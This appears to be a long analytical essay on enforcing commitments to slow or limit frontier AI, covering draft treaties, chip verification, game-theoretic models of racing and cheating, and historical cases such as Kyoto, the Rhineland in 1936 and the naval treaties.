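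The EU's top court ruled in 2004 that ministers could not suspend the procedure in that way. But it accepted that a recommendation could fail for lack of votes, so the court could not make ministers punish anyone. Governments loosened the rules in 2005. In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the default, so a fine proposed by the Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days.

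Suppose nine equal countries vote on whether to fine a tenth, and a decision takes six votes. Under the old rule, four could block the fine by withholding their support, but under the new one, blocking it takes six. A large country can usually find a few friends who fear being fined next, but finding a majority is harder.

The change has made less difference than one might expect from these numbers, because the Commission still has to propose the fine. In 2016 ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits, but the Commission proposed fines of zero. As of 2025 the EU had never fined a country for running an excessive deficit. Reversing the default moved the political pressure from the ministers to the Commission. The Iran snapback likewise depended on three governments to trigger it, and they waited until the rule was about to expire.

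### Leaving before the bill arrives

A state that dislikes a penalty can also withdraw from the treaty, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 an average of 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17% above it. Canada could have covered the difference by buying emission credits from other countries, but its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost at C$14 billion. Kent also argued that the protocol could not work because it did not bind the two largest emitters, the United States and China.

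The Kyoto Protocol let a country leave with one year's notice. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its exit took effect a year later, 16 days before the five-year target period ended. Because the penalty for missing the target applied only to countries that stayed, nobody could then hold Canada to it. The penalty was to make up the shortfall in the next period with 30% added, so a country that had missed by 100 million tons would have owed 130 million.

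Canada had several years to see that it would miss its target, so a one-year notice period did not stop it from withdrawing. A longer notice period might have kept it in, as might a clause requiring departing countries to meet their obligations for the whole period. But stricter terms could also have discouraged Canada from joining.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the same trade-off in an imagined treaty between China and the NATO countries that limits the computing power used to train a model. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless all the parties consent or they meant to allow withdrawal. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks these might be met if a country outside the treaty gained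 a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and Finke expects a state with no legal way out to be more likely to cheat.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast a country outside the treaty could catch up. If such a country obtains enough chips and starts building a data center, the signatories need to be free of the treaty before the data center is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data center had taken about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods shorter than four months.

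A short notice period protects a signatory from outsiders, but it gives the other signatories less time to prepare for its departure. If the country that leaves is already ahead, four months may not be long enough for the rest to respond usefully. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so a great power would stay mainly to protect its reputation. That leaves V in the formula, and V may be smallest for a country that expects advanced AI to make it less dependent on others.

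### A ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, less than some near-frontier models already used in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

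The coalition would find the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster just under that limit, running at half its theoretical speed, would need about four years to complete a banned training run. Inspectors would also interview researchers, and states would protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence agencies.

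MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so states need a way to check an owner's claim that its chips are only running models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. A treaty signed in a hurry would have to rely more on people inspecting data centers in person.

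MIRI's draft keeps the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to remove. If someone suspects a secret site, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host country must give access within 24 hours. But the Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and presumably a ruling that it had broken the treaty.

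The draft deals with this by letting states act alone. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include hacking to sabotage the effort, seizing chips, and launching military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The other parties agree not to retaliate. Acheson had similarly argued that only force could stop a great power from breaking the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues write the threat of force into the treaty because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the terms.

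A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still be attacked afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms go well beyond any exit clause the drafters found in earlier treaties. Canada avoided a bill by leaving the Kyoto Protocol, but a country that followed this agreement's exit terms would lose the chips and equipment that made leaving attractive.

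A withdrawing country would have to hand over its chips voluntarily, though. If the United States pulled ahead, gave notice and kept its chips, China would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that stopping withdrawals is hard in practice, and mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. In the version of their paper presented at a 2026 conference, they also say that their methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. Because the treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, a country that broke it openly might need little time to build superintelligence. Destroying the chips and their supply chain might extend that to a decade or more, but at a much higher cost.

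Progress in algorithms is another weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, to give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to less than one chip within three years. The draft therefore bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence, but compliance with that ban is much harder to verify than the location of chips. The drafters think the whole package would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but that there was no political will for it.

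### Pacing with inspectors

Other proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, tentatively offers four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Option | What auditors would check |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | That companies are not improving their best models, for example because all their computing power goes to customers |
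| Limits on computing power | That about 70% serves customers and 25% goes to safety research, most of it published |
| Older models for research | That AI used in AI research finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Maximum risk | That outside assessors put a company's risk below a set level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month |

A government could use its ordinary legal powers against a company that broke these rules. But the group does not try to make domestic pacing survive a change in the balance of power. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also admits that assessing risk is subjective, that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a malicious government could use the risk rule to punish a company it disliked.

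With China in the agreement, a slowdown could last much longer. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the two countries could start without new technology by putting inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and computing logs, but not change them. Companies already record most of this, and Choussat and Khoja think foreign spies can steal much of it anyway. If either country later expelled the inspectors, the other could respond with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, or cyberattacks on training runs. Those responses need no vote, but they would slow a rival more than they would stop it. A country with a large stock of chips could keep working for some time after losing its suppliers.

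### Data centers that a rival can destroy

The AI Futures Project proposes a harsher response in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. In Plan A, governments hold back progress in AI software but let companies keep building data centers, and companies publish all their AI research so that rivals can spot violations at once.

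Those data centers would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, could then go. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast. The figures below assume the explosion would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030.

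| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Plan A thus makes G grow every year the deal holds. Its remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes two ways to do it. American and Chinese chips could be made to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. Or the United States could build its new data centers within China's reach, in a country like Mongolia, while China built its own in a country like Canada. Plan A is meant to leave neither side with the new data centers after a seizure, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal panel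 wanted a seizure to leave every side with similar plants.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could destroy the American data centers, but it would have to expect the United States to destroy its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking first. Here, it would discourage the side that is supposed to punish the breach. As robots and factories came to depend on AI, the punishment might also have to extend to much of the economy.

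The punishment could also leave China further behind. Under Plan A, China would have a little more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. Both countries would also keep some older chips in storage, beyond the reach of the agreement, and the United States' stored chips would have ten times the computing power of China's. If each country destroyed the other's data centers, China would fall from roughly half of America's computing power to a tenth. The United States might also have copied its improved models elsewhere before the attack.

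Kokotajlo concedes much of this. Asked what would happen if a country pulled out and nobody was willing to destroy the data centers, he imagines a new president who strongly favors AI and American companies that say they see a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries might have doubts but be too afraid of the economic damage to act, so the United States "calls their bluff" and goes ahead. He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare, and because countries that were truly terrified would destroy the data centers. He wants the punishment to be expensive so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute. But a leader could then get away with any breach that frightened rival countries only moderately, or that they took too long to understand.

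Forethought suggests letting a reliable AI system destroy the data centers automatically when it detects a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. Forethought also suggests banning new data centers and letting software improve slowly, so that if the treaty collapsed, there would be less computing power to race with. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but points out that countries can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data center.

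Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A goes into detail about making computing power visible and destroyable but has no real procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo recalls an estimate of about 15% for the chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

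### Chips with built-in guarantees

Both the MIRI draft and Plan A mention chips that a rival could shut off. Engineers would have to build them so that neither side could cheat. One design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and limit what it does next. The case would disable the device if someone tried to open it.

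In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how rival states could come to trust such a device. Existing commercial security chips are probably not good enough, and a state might suspect a hidden flaw in anything its rival designed. The two sides could design the device together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own guard processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each state would then need to trust only its own processor and the case around both.

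Inspectors would also watch the factories and take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Testing three in a thousand would raise that to 95%. Smaller-scale cheating would be harder to catch, and a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie also warn that existing chips without guarantees would need separate controls, and that some small clusters would probably escape. They rely on retaliation to deter cheating that is detected.

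An operating license could make some of that retaliation automatic. If each chip needed regular approval from several countries to keep running, a state that left the agreement would lose its computing power unless the others agreed to renew, much as Iran lost its sanctions relief. Russia could declare the return of sanctions void and keep trading, but a similar declaration would not restart a chip. The leading state would have to defeat the hardware, though it would have the chips on its own territory and perhaps the best AI in the world to help search for flaws.

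The length of the license matters too. In Forethought's figures for 2033, an intelligence explosion takes about two weeks, so a state that had just renewed a 30-day license could finish one before the license expired. A one-day license would cut the state off much sooner, but any fault in the approval system lasting more than a day would shut down every country's licensed chips.

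## Does the gain from breaking a promise outgrow the penalty?

Some commitments rely on the threat of retaliation, such as a chip license that rivals must keep renewing or a company's promise to slow down only while others do. Supporters of both expect the fear of a renewed race to make each party keep its promise. Supporters of law, or of money paid in advance, expect that fear to fail when the promise comes due. Several formal models bear on this disagreement, the oldest about price-fixing and war and the newest, from 2026, about AI.

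### Price agreements in a boom

Companies that keep prices high by unspoken agreement can't sue a member that undercuts the rest. They can only threaten to go back to competing, which would wipe out everyone's extra profit. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) showed that this threat can be weakest during a boom.

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product, and all of them see how strong demand is before they set their prices. If everyone charges the agreed price, each earns Π. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns about NΠ, so cheating gains it (N − 1)Π. The others then compete on price forever, and the cheat loses K, the present value of its future profits from the agreement. A firm therefore cheats when

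(N − 1)Π > K

Strong demand raises Π, and therefore the gain from cheating. It doesn't raise the penalty, K, because in this model demand today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow. Above a certain level of demand, the gain exceeds the penalty, and firms cannot sustain the full price.

In a simple example, three firms would each earn 10 in a normal year and 60 in a boom, which comes one year in five. Future profits are worth five times an average year's profit. Cheating in a normal year gains a firm 20, too little to tempt it. In a boom, whether cheating pays depends on how much the agreement requires.

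| What the firms agree to do in a boom | Profit for each | Gain from cheating | Future profits at stake | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the full price | 60 | 120 | 100 | No |
| Charge a reduced price | 40 | 80 | 80 | Just |
| Compete freely | 0 | 0 | 40 | There is nothing to break |

The firms do best with the reduced price, which gives up a third of the boom's profit but keeps the agreement alive. In an earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between the full price and competition. Those firms know that the full price will fail in a boom, so each expects the others to compete and does the same. They also have less to lose in normal years, 40 instead of 80 in this example, which weakens the agreement in those years too.

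If reaching a dangerous capability raises the gain from breaking a promise to stop all work above any penalty rivals can threaten, a company might still keep a promise to slow down by a third. The smaller duty would have to be in the original text, though, because a company that weakens its promise once the gain has risen looks much like one that is abandoning it.

Evidence from industry is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which had price wars when demand was high. They also noted that cement prices tended to fall in good times. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test on American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, although profit margins in high-margin industries behaved more as the model predicts.

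The result also depends on two assumptions that may not fit AI. The first is that firms don't expect a boom to last. If they did, their expected future profits would rise along with the gain from cheating, so the threatened penalty would grow too. The second is that a cheating firm can serve the whole market. When extra output is very expensive, a cheating firm can't sell much more in a boom than at other times, while firms that hold the price steady earn more, so the temptation to cheat can fall. A developer short of chips is in roughly this position with its customers, but it can still use a better model to build the next one without serving more customers.

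### When one side expects to grow stronger

After a price war, every firm is as able to punish as it was before. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) studied conflicts that leave some parties less able to punish. War is costly, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting, and Fearon wanted to know why states sometimes fail to reach it.

Suppose one state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will rise to p₂ next period, where it will stay. Once the state is stronger, it will demand as much as its rival will tolerate, whatever it promised earlier. The most it can offer today is everything in dispute for one period. If that doesn't make up for all the later periods, the declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. This happens when

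δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, and c is the declining state's cost of war. Nobody in this story is confused about who is stronger, and nobody's aims change. The declining state doesn't expect an attack either. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and first strikes, and gave a general condition for it. Two parties are dividing a stream of benefits worth B in total. At time t, each could use force to secure M₁(t) or M₂(t) for itself, but force destroys part of the stream. Party 1 is growing stronger. It can credibly offer all of today's benefits, plus whatever will be left after it has taken what its future strength allows. Every bargain fails if

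δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

If what the rising party can take by force grows in a single period by more than the two parties together would save by not fighting, no offer is enough to prevent a fight.

For patient states dividing territory, this becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the prize and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 70% of what survives, or 56% of the original prize. If it waits, its rival can demand 56% and leave it 44%, so it fights now. With d at 20%, any shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy half the prize, no shift is large enough.

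A developer or country that expects to pull far ahead has the same problem. It may sincerely promise to slow down or share the benefits once it leads, but its rivals know they will then have little power to enforce that promise. They therefore have reason to race or sabotage it while they still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory, argues that this significantly raises the risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

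Powell's condition applies to shifts in power that are both large and rapid. If power shifts slowly enough, the rising party has time to compensate the other along the way. Powell also discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over land that adds to military strength. As long as small concessions cause small changes in strength, the states never fight. But if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, makes a sudden difference, patient states may go to war over it. An AI capability that let its owner disable a rival's defenses would make a similarly sudden difference.

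Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarizes an objection by Debs and Monteiro. States often choose to build up their power, for example by starting a nuclear program. In that case, they argue, a coming shift in power can explain a preventive war only if there is also uncertainty about what the other side is doing. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over a nuclear program that didn't exist. If they are right, a clear view of a rival's AI projects could prevent some of the breakdowns that Fearon and Powell describe.

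### A sanction that never shrinks

None of these models includes an accident. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds the risk of one to a race between two developers. In each of about 100 rounds, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

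If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Below about 33%, carelessness is better even for the two developers together. Above about 78%, developers learn to take precautions without any help. Between those levels, both would be better off if both were careful, but the careless strategy spreads.

Han and colleagues then let developers sign a mutual safety pledge. Signatories take precautions only if the other developer has also signed, and the other developer or an institution slows anyone who signs and cheats. Developers who refuse to sign face no sanction. The pledge made development much safer in the middle range without discouraging useful risks in the lowest range. But when punishing harmed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

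The pledge needs enforcement, and Han and colleagues assume that enforcement always works. In their model, a cheat loses the same amount of speed however valuable the prize is, and the punisher is never too weak or too dependent on the cheat to act. Their result supports binding voluntary pledges in ordinary conditions, but they don't test what happens when the event that makes a pledge come due also weakens the sanction.

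### When disaster would ruin everyone

In Han's race, only the careless developer loses its winnings. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, whichever one caused it. The shared loss gives each company a selfish reason for restraint.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed from zero to one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those two values. A disaster is possible only when the most capable model exceeds what safety research can handle, and it may become more likely as that gap widens. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own models advance and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's models advance.

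Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both companies always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they advance only as fast as safety research when they are level. Under pacing, a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of danger that would make racing as costly as it actually is.

| Effective hazard | Which pattern can sustain itself | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
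|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit comes from comparing both companies racing with both pacing. Racing increases speed by 1 − g, and each unit of shared progress is worth α − β to each company. The upper limit applies to a company whose rival will race no matter what. If the company slows down, it gives up α for each unit of progress, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

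Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and both companies would be better off pacing. But a company with a small lead that slows down against a rival that never does ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the company race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

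Industry leaders' statements about themselves fit this middle range. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence because the speakers give up nothing by making them.

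A higher hazard, faster safety research and more patience all favor pacing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever models are ahead of safety research. If g, the speed of safety research, is 0.5, only racing can sustain itself. If g rose to 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing could sustain itself, because companies would give up very little speed by staying safe. Patience matters when the danger grows as the race goes on, since a patient company cares more about the later, riskier stages.

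A trigger can therefore strengthen a promise. If researchers discover that the newest models are much harder to control than anyone thought, every company has more to lose by racing, so G falls in the formula from the roofer's case.

Two things could cancel this effect. First, the same discovery may also make the models much more valuable. If α and β both doubled, the limits would double too, and the hazard would have to double just to leave the companies in the same position. Second, the danger may not threaten the companies themselves. An AI model that helped a terrorist make a weapon could kill thousands of people and leave its developer in business. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, the developer would then have no reason to slow down. They note that pacing would be easier if companies also cared about losses to society.

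### How long cheating stays hidden

Retaliation comes too late if a company can build a large lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each company hide its newest models for a period L before releasing them. A company that races in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. Pacing fails however short the delay when the hazard is low, and can survive any delay when the hazard is high enough. In between, pacing can survive delays only up to a maximum length. With the values in the table and a profit discount rate of 3, raising a constant hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples that maximum. Evaluators inside the companies could help by shortening the real delay.

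But more openness doesn't always help. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can never restart. If each company can instantly see the other stop, the race ends by the time another step would add less to profits, in percentage terms, than to the risk of losing them. A company can safely stop there because its rival will see it and stop too. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster, since neither can count on the other to respond in time.

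The outcome also depends on trust, since each company may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when it is high, two rational companies almost always stop. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and faster detection can at first make things worse. If a company will soon learn that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so they may both wait. Detection has to become faster still before stopping at once makes sense again.

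### How strongly the prize pulls

Fudenberg and Koh show the direction of each effect but don't estimate its size. Gan (2026) assigns numbers to a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a large commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

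Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each extra month can reduce the total danger. A company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the company needs a reduction of about 8.3% a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this. The rest is three times the discount rate, because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. Under a common rule chosen to maximize the companies' joint value, a reduction of 0.25% would justify the delay.

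| Arrangement | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops and the others respond | Not given | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

In these cases every company uses 5% of its computing power for safety. Gan also raised that share to 25% for everyone, as a stricter safety regime might. The companies responded by racing harder, raising the share they devoted to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which leaves each company free to choose its speed, would lower the risk somewhat but would not slow the race.

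The 4.1% is less practical than it sounds. Under the common rule with no limit on delay, companies at the usual safety share use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which is close to a complete halt and lasts for years. A rule that could add only one year would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, not much better than the 53.6% with more safety effort alone. The model's results therefore support a long slowdown much more strongly than a short one.

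The figures also start from a 75% risk, which is the AI Futures Project's guess about an unrestrained race. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and the pull of the prize explains less of the difference. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the prize's pull would have to be to produce a race that fast, but it can't prove that the prize drives the race. If the race would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes that level of spending a stable choice.

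Adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's main calculations. Two racing companies devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four devote 95% and face an 81% chance. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the speed of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

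### A pause that uses up its own warning time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan treats rivalry between countries separately, supposing that a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position, partly because it can no longer learn from the leader as it catches up. But both countries keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months.

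The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. Once that monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, the agreement can't sustain itself. In Gan's example this happens when the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can sustain itself |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
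| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, about twice as long as the best of these. Forethought's suggestion of banning new data centers would address the problem directly, since the growing stock of chips shortens the warning time. If the follower country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the outset, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

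Gan assumes fixed payoffs for both countries and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. That window might shrink as well. Even while cooperation can sustain itself, both countries may still race if each expects the other to.

### Which facts would decide between them

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the gain, the danger and the penalty.

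| Model | What raises the gain | Whom a disaster or war hurts | What happens to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotemberg and Saloner | A temporary boom | No disaster in the model | Stays the same |
| Powell | A shift in power | Both sides | The rising side has less to fear |
| Han and colleagues | Nothing, since the prize is fixed | The careless developer | Stays the same |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher returns to progress | Both companies | The rival races too, after a delay |
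| Gan, on countries | Nothing, since payoffs are fixed | Both countries | Comes too late as chips accumulate |

Perhaps the most important difference is whether a dangerous model threatens its own developer. Lenders, insurers and investors could lose money by misjudging this. If they charged a developer more after its models escaped control, that would suggest the danger falls partly on the company, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. If the company's value rose because the same models were highly capable, the boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's model would be the better guide.

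It is easier to measure how long a lead lasts. Sales figures show how many customers a company keeps after a rival releases something better. If customers switch within weeks, a month's head start is worth little, and κ should be lower than Gan's value. But a company can lose customers and still gain from using its best models for research. Outsiders would need to see whether the gap between the leader and its rivals grows as the leader's AI takes over more of that research. A growing gap would point to Powell's problem, in which rivals can no longer punish the leader.

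A developer's position in the race may also matter as much as the size of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that must each choose whether to race or pause, and it allows for a gap between them. The state in front may pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Evidence that trailing developers spend less on testing as they fall further behind would support this. If they do, a promise by the leader alone would be less useful.

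Evaluators could supply two more of the missing numbers. One is how long a company uses a new model internally before outsiders learn what it can do. The other is how long a company working in secret would need to build a lead its rivals could not close. If outsiders learned after three months and the lead took six months to build, rivals would discover a breach in time to respond, and the threat to resume racing might still deter it. If AI-driven research cut the time needed to build the lead to one month, a company could have that lead before its rivals knew it had broken its promise.

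## Have states kept arms agreements when power shifted?

### The Rhineland, 1936

Detecting a breach quickly is useful only if somebody responds. On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, a zone along Germany's western border, and all of Europe knew the same day. The Treaty of Versailles had barred Germany from keeping soldiers or fortifications there after the First World War. Germany had accepted the ban voluntarily in the main Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Britain and Italy promised to help France and Belgium if Germany broke it.

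Each guarantor decided for itself whether this promise had come due. In a flagrant case it had to help at once, but only if it concluded that Germany had committed unprovoked aggression and that immediate action was necessary.

In 1925, Allied troops still occupied part of the Rhineland, and Germany's army could have no more than 100,000 men. The last Allied troops left in 1930, and Hitler brought back conscription in 1935. By 1936 Italy was fighting in Ethiopia, resented the sanctions that Britain had helped to organize, and let Germany know that it would not act. France had a caretaker government and an election a few weeks away. Its generals greatly overestimated the German force and told ministers that France would have to mobilize to expel it. Britain had few soldiers to send, and many British people saw nothing wrong with Germany moving troops around its own territory. The League of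 Nations found Germany in breach twelve days after its troops entered the Rhineland, but nobody imposed a penalty.

Later commentators often called this the last easy chance to stop Hitler. Historians now emphasize that the public and elites in both countries strongly opposed fighting, and that neither country had an army ready to march in.

British ministers had known for years that their Locarno guarantee to France was weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the minutes of a cabinet committee that discussed disarmament in 1933. The committee heard that if Britain accepted permanent inspection of its own forces, France would see "that our obligation under Locarno was, in fact, of no use at all". Britain therefore had a reason to hide this weakness from France.

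### Warships, 1922 to 1938

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their largest warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited smaller ships too. Neither treaty had inspectors or a court, but if one country cheated, the others could build more ships.

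Coe and Vaynman think the limits on battleships worked because the ships were huge and took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could count them. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". A ship's size was harder to check than its existence. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, report that the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20% heavier than announced, and that two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons despite a 33,000-ton limit. They cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. They also count as a violation the Yamato, a Japanese battleship almost twice as heavy as announced, but Japan began building it in November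 1937, after the Washington treaty ended.

Japan withdrew lawfully from the Washington Naval Treaty. Its navy had long resented having a lower limit than Britain and the United States, and Japan's relations with both countries worsened after it seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, which ended the treaty for all parties at the end of 1936.

Leaving the naval treaties turned out badly for Japan. The United States had far more steel and shipyards, and in 1940 Congress authorized an expansion of the fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of the American navy's size in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, well below the 60% treaty ratio that many Japanese officers had found humiliating. This expected decline gave Japan a reason to attack early, much as Powell's theory of shifting power would predict.

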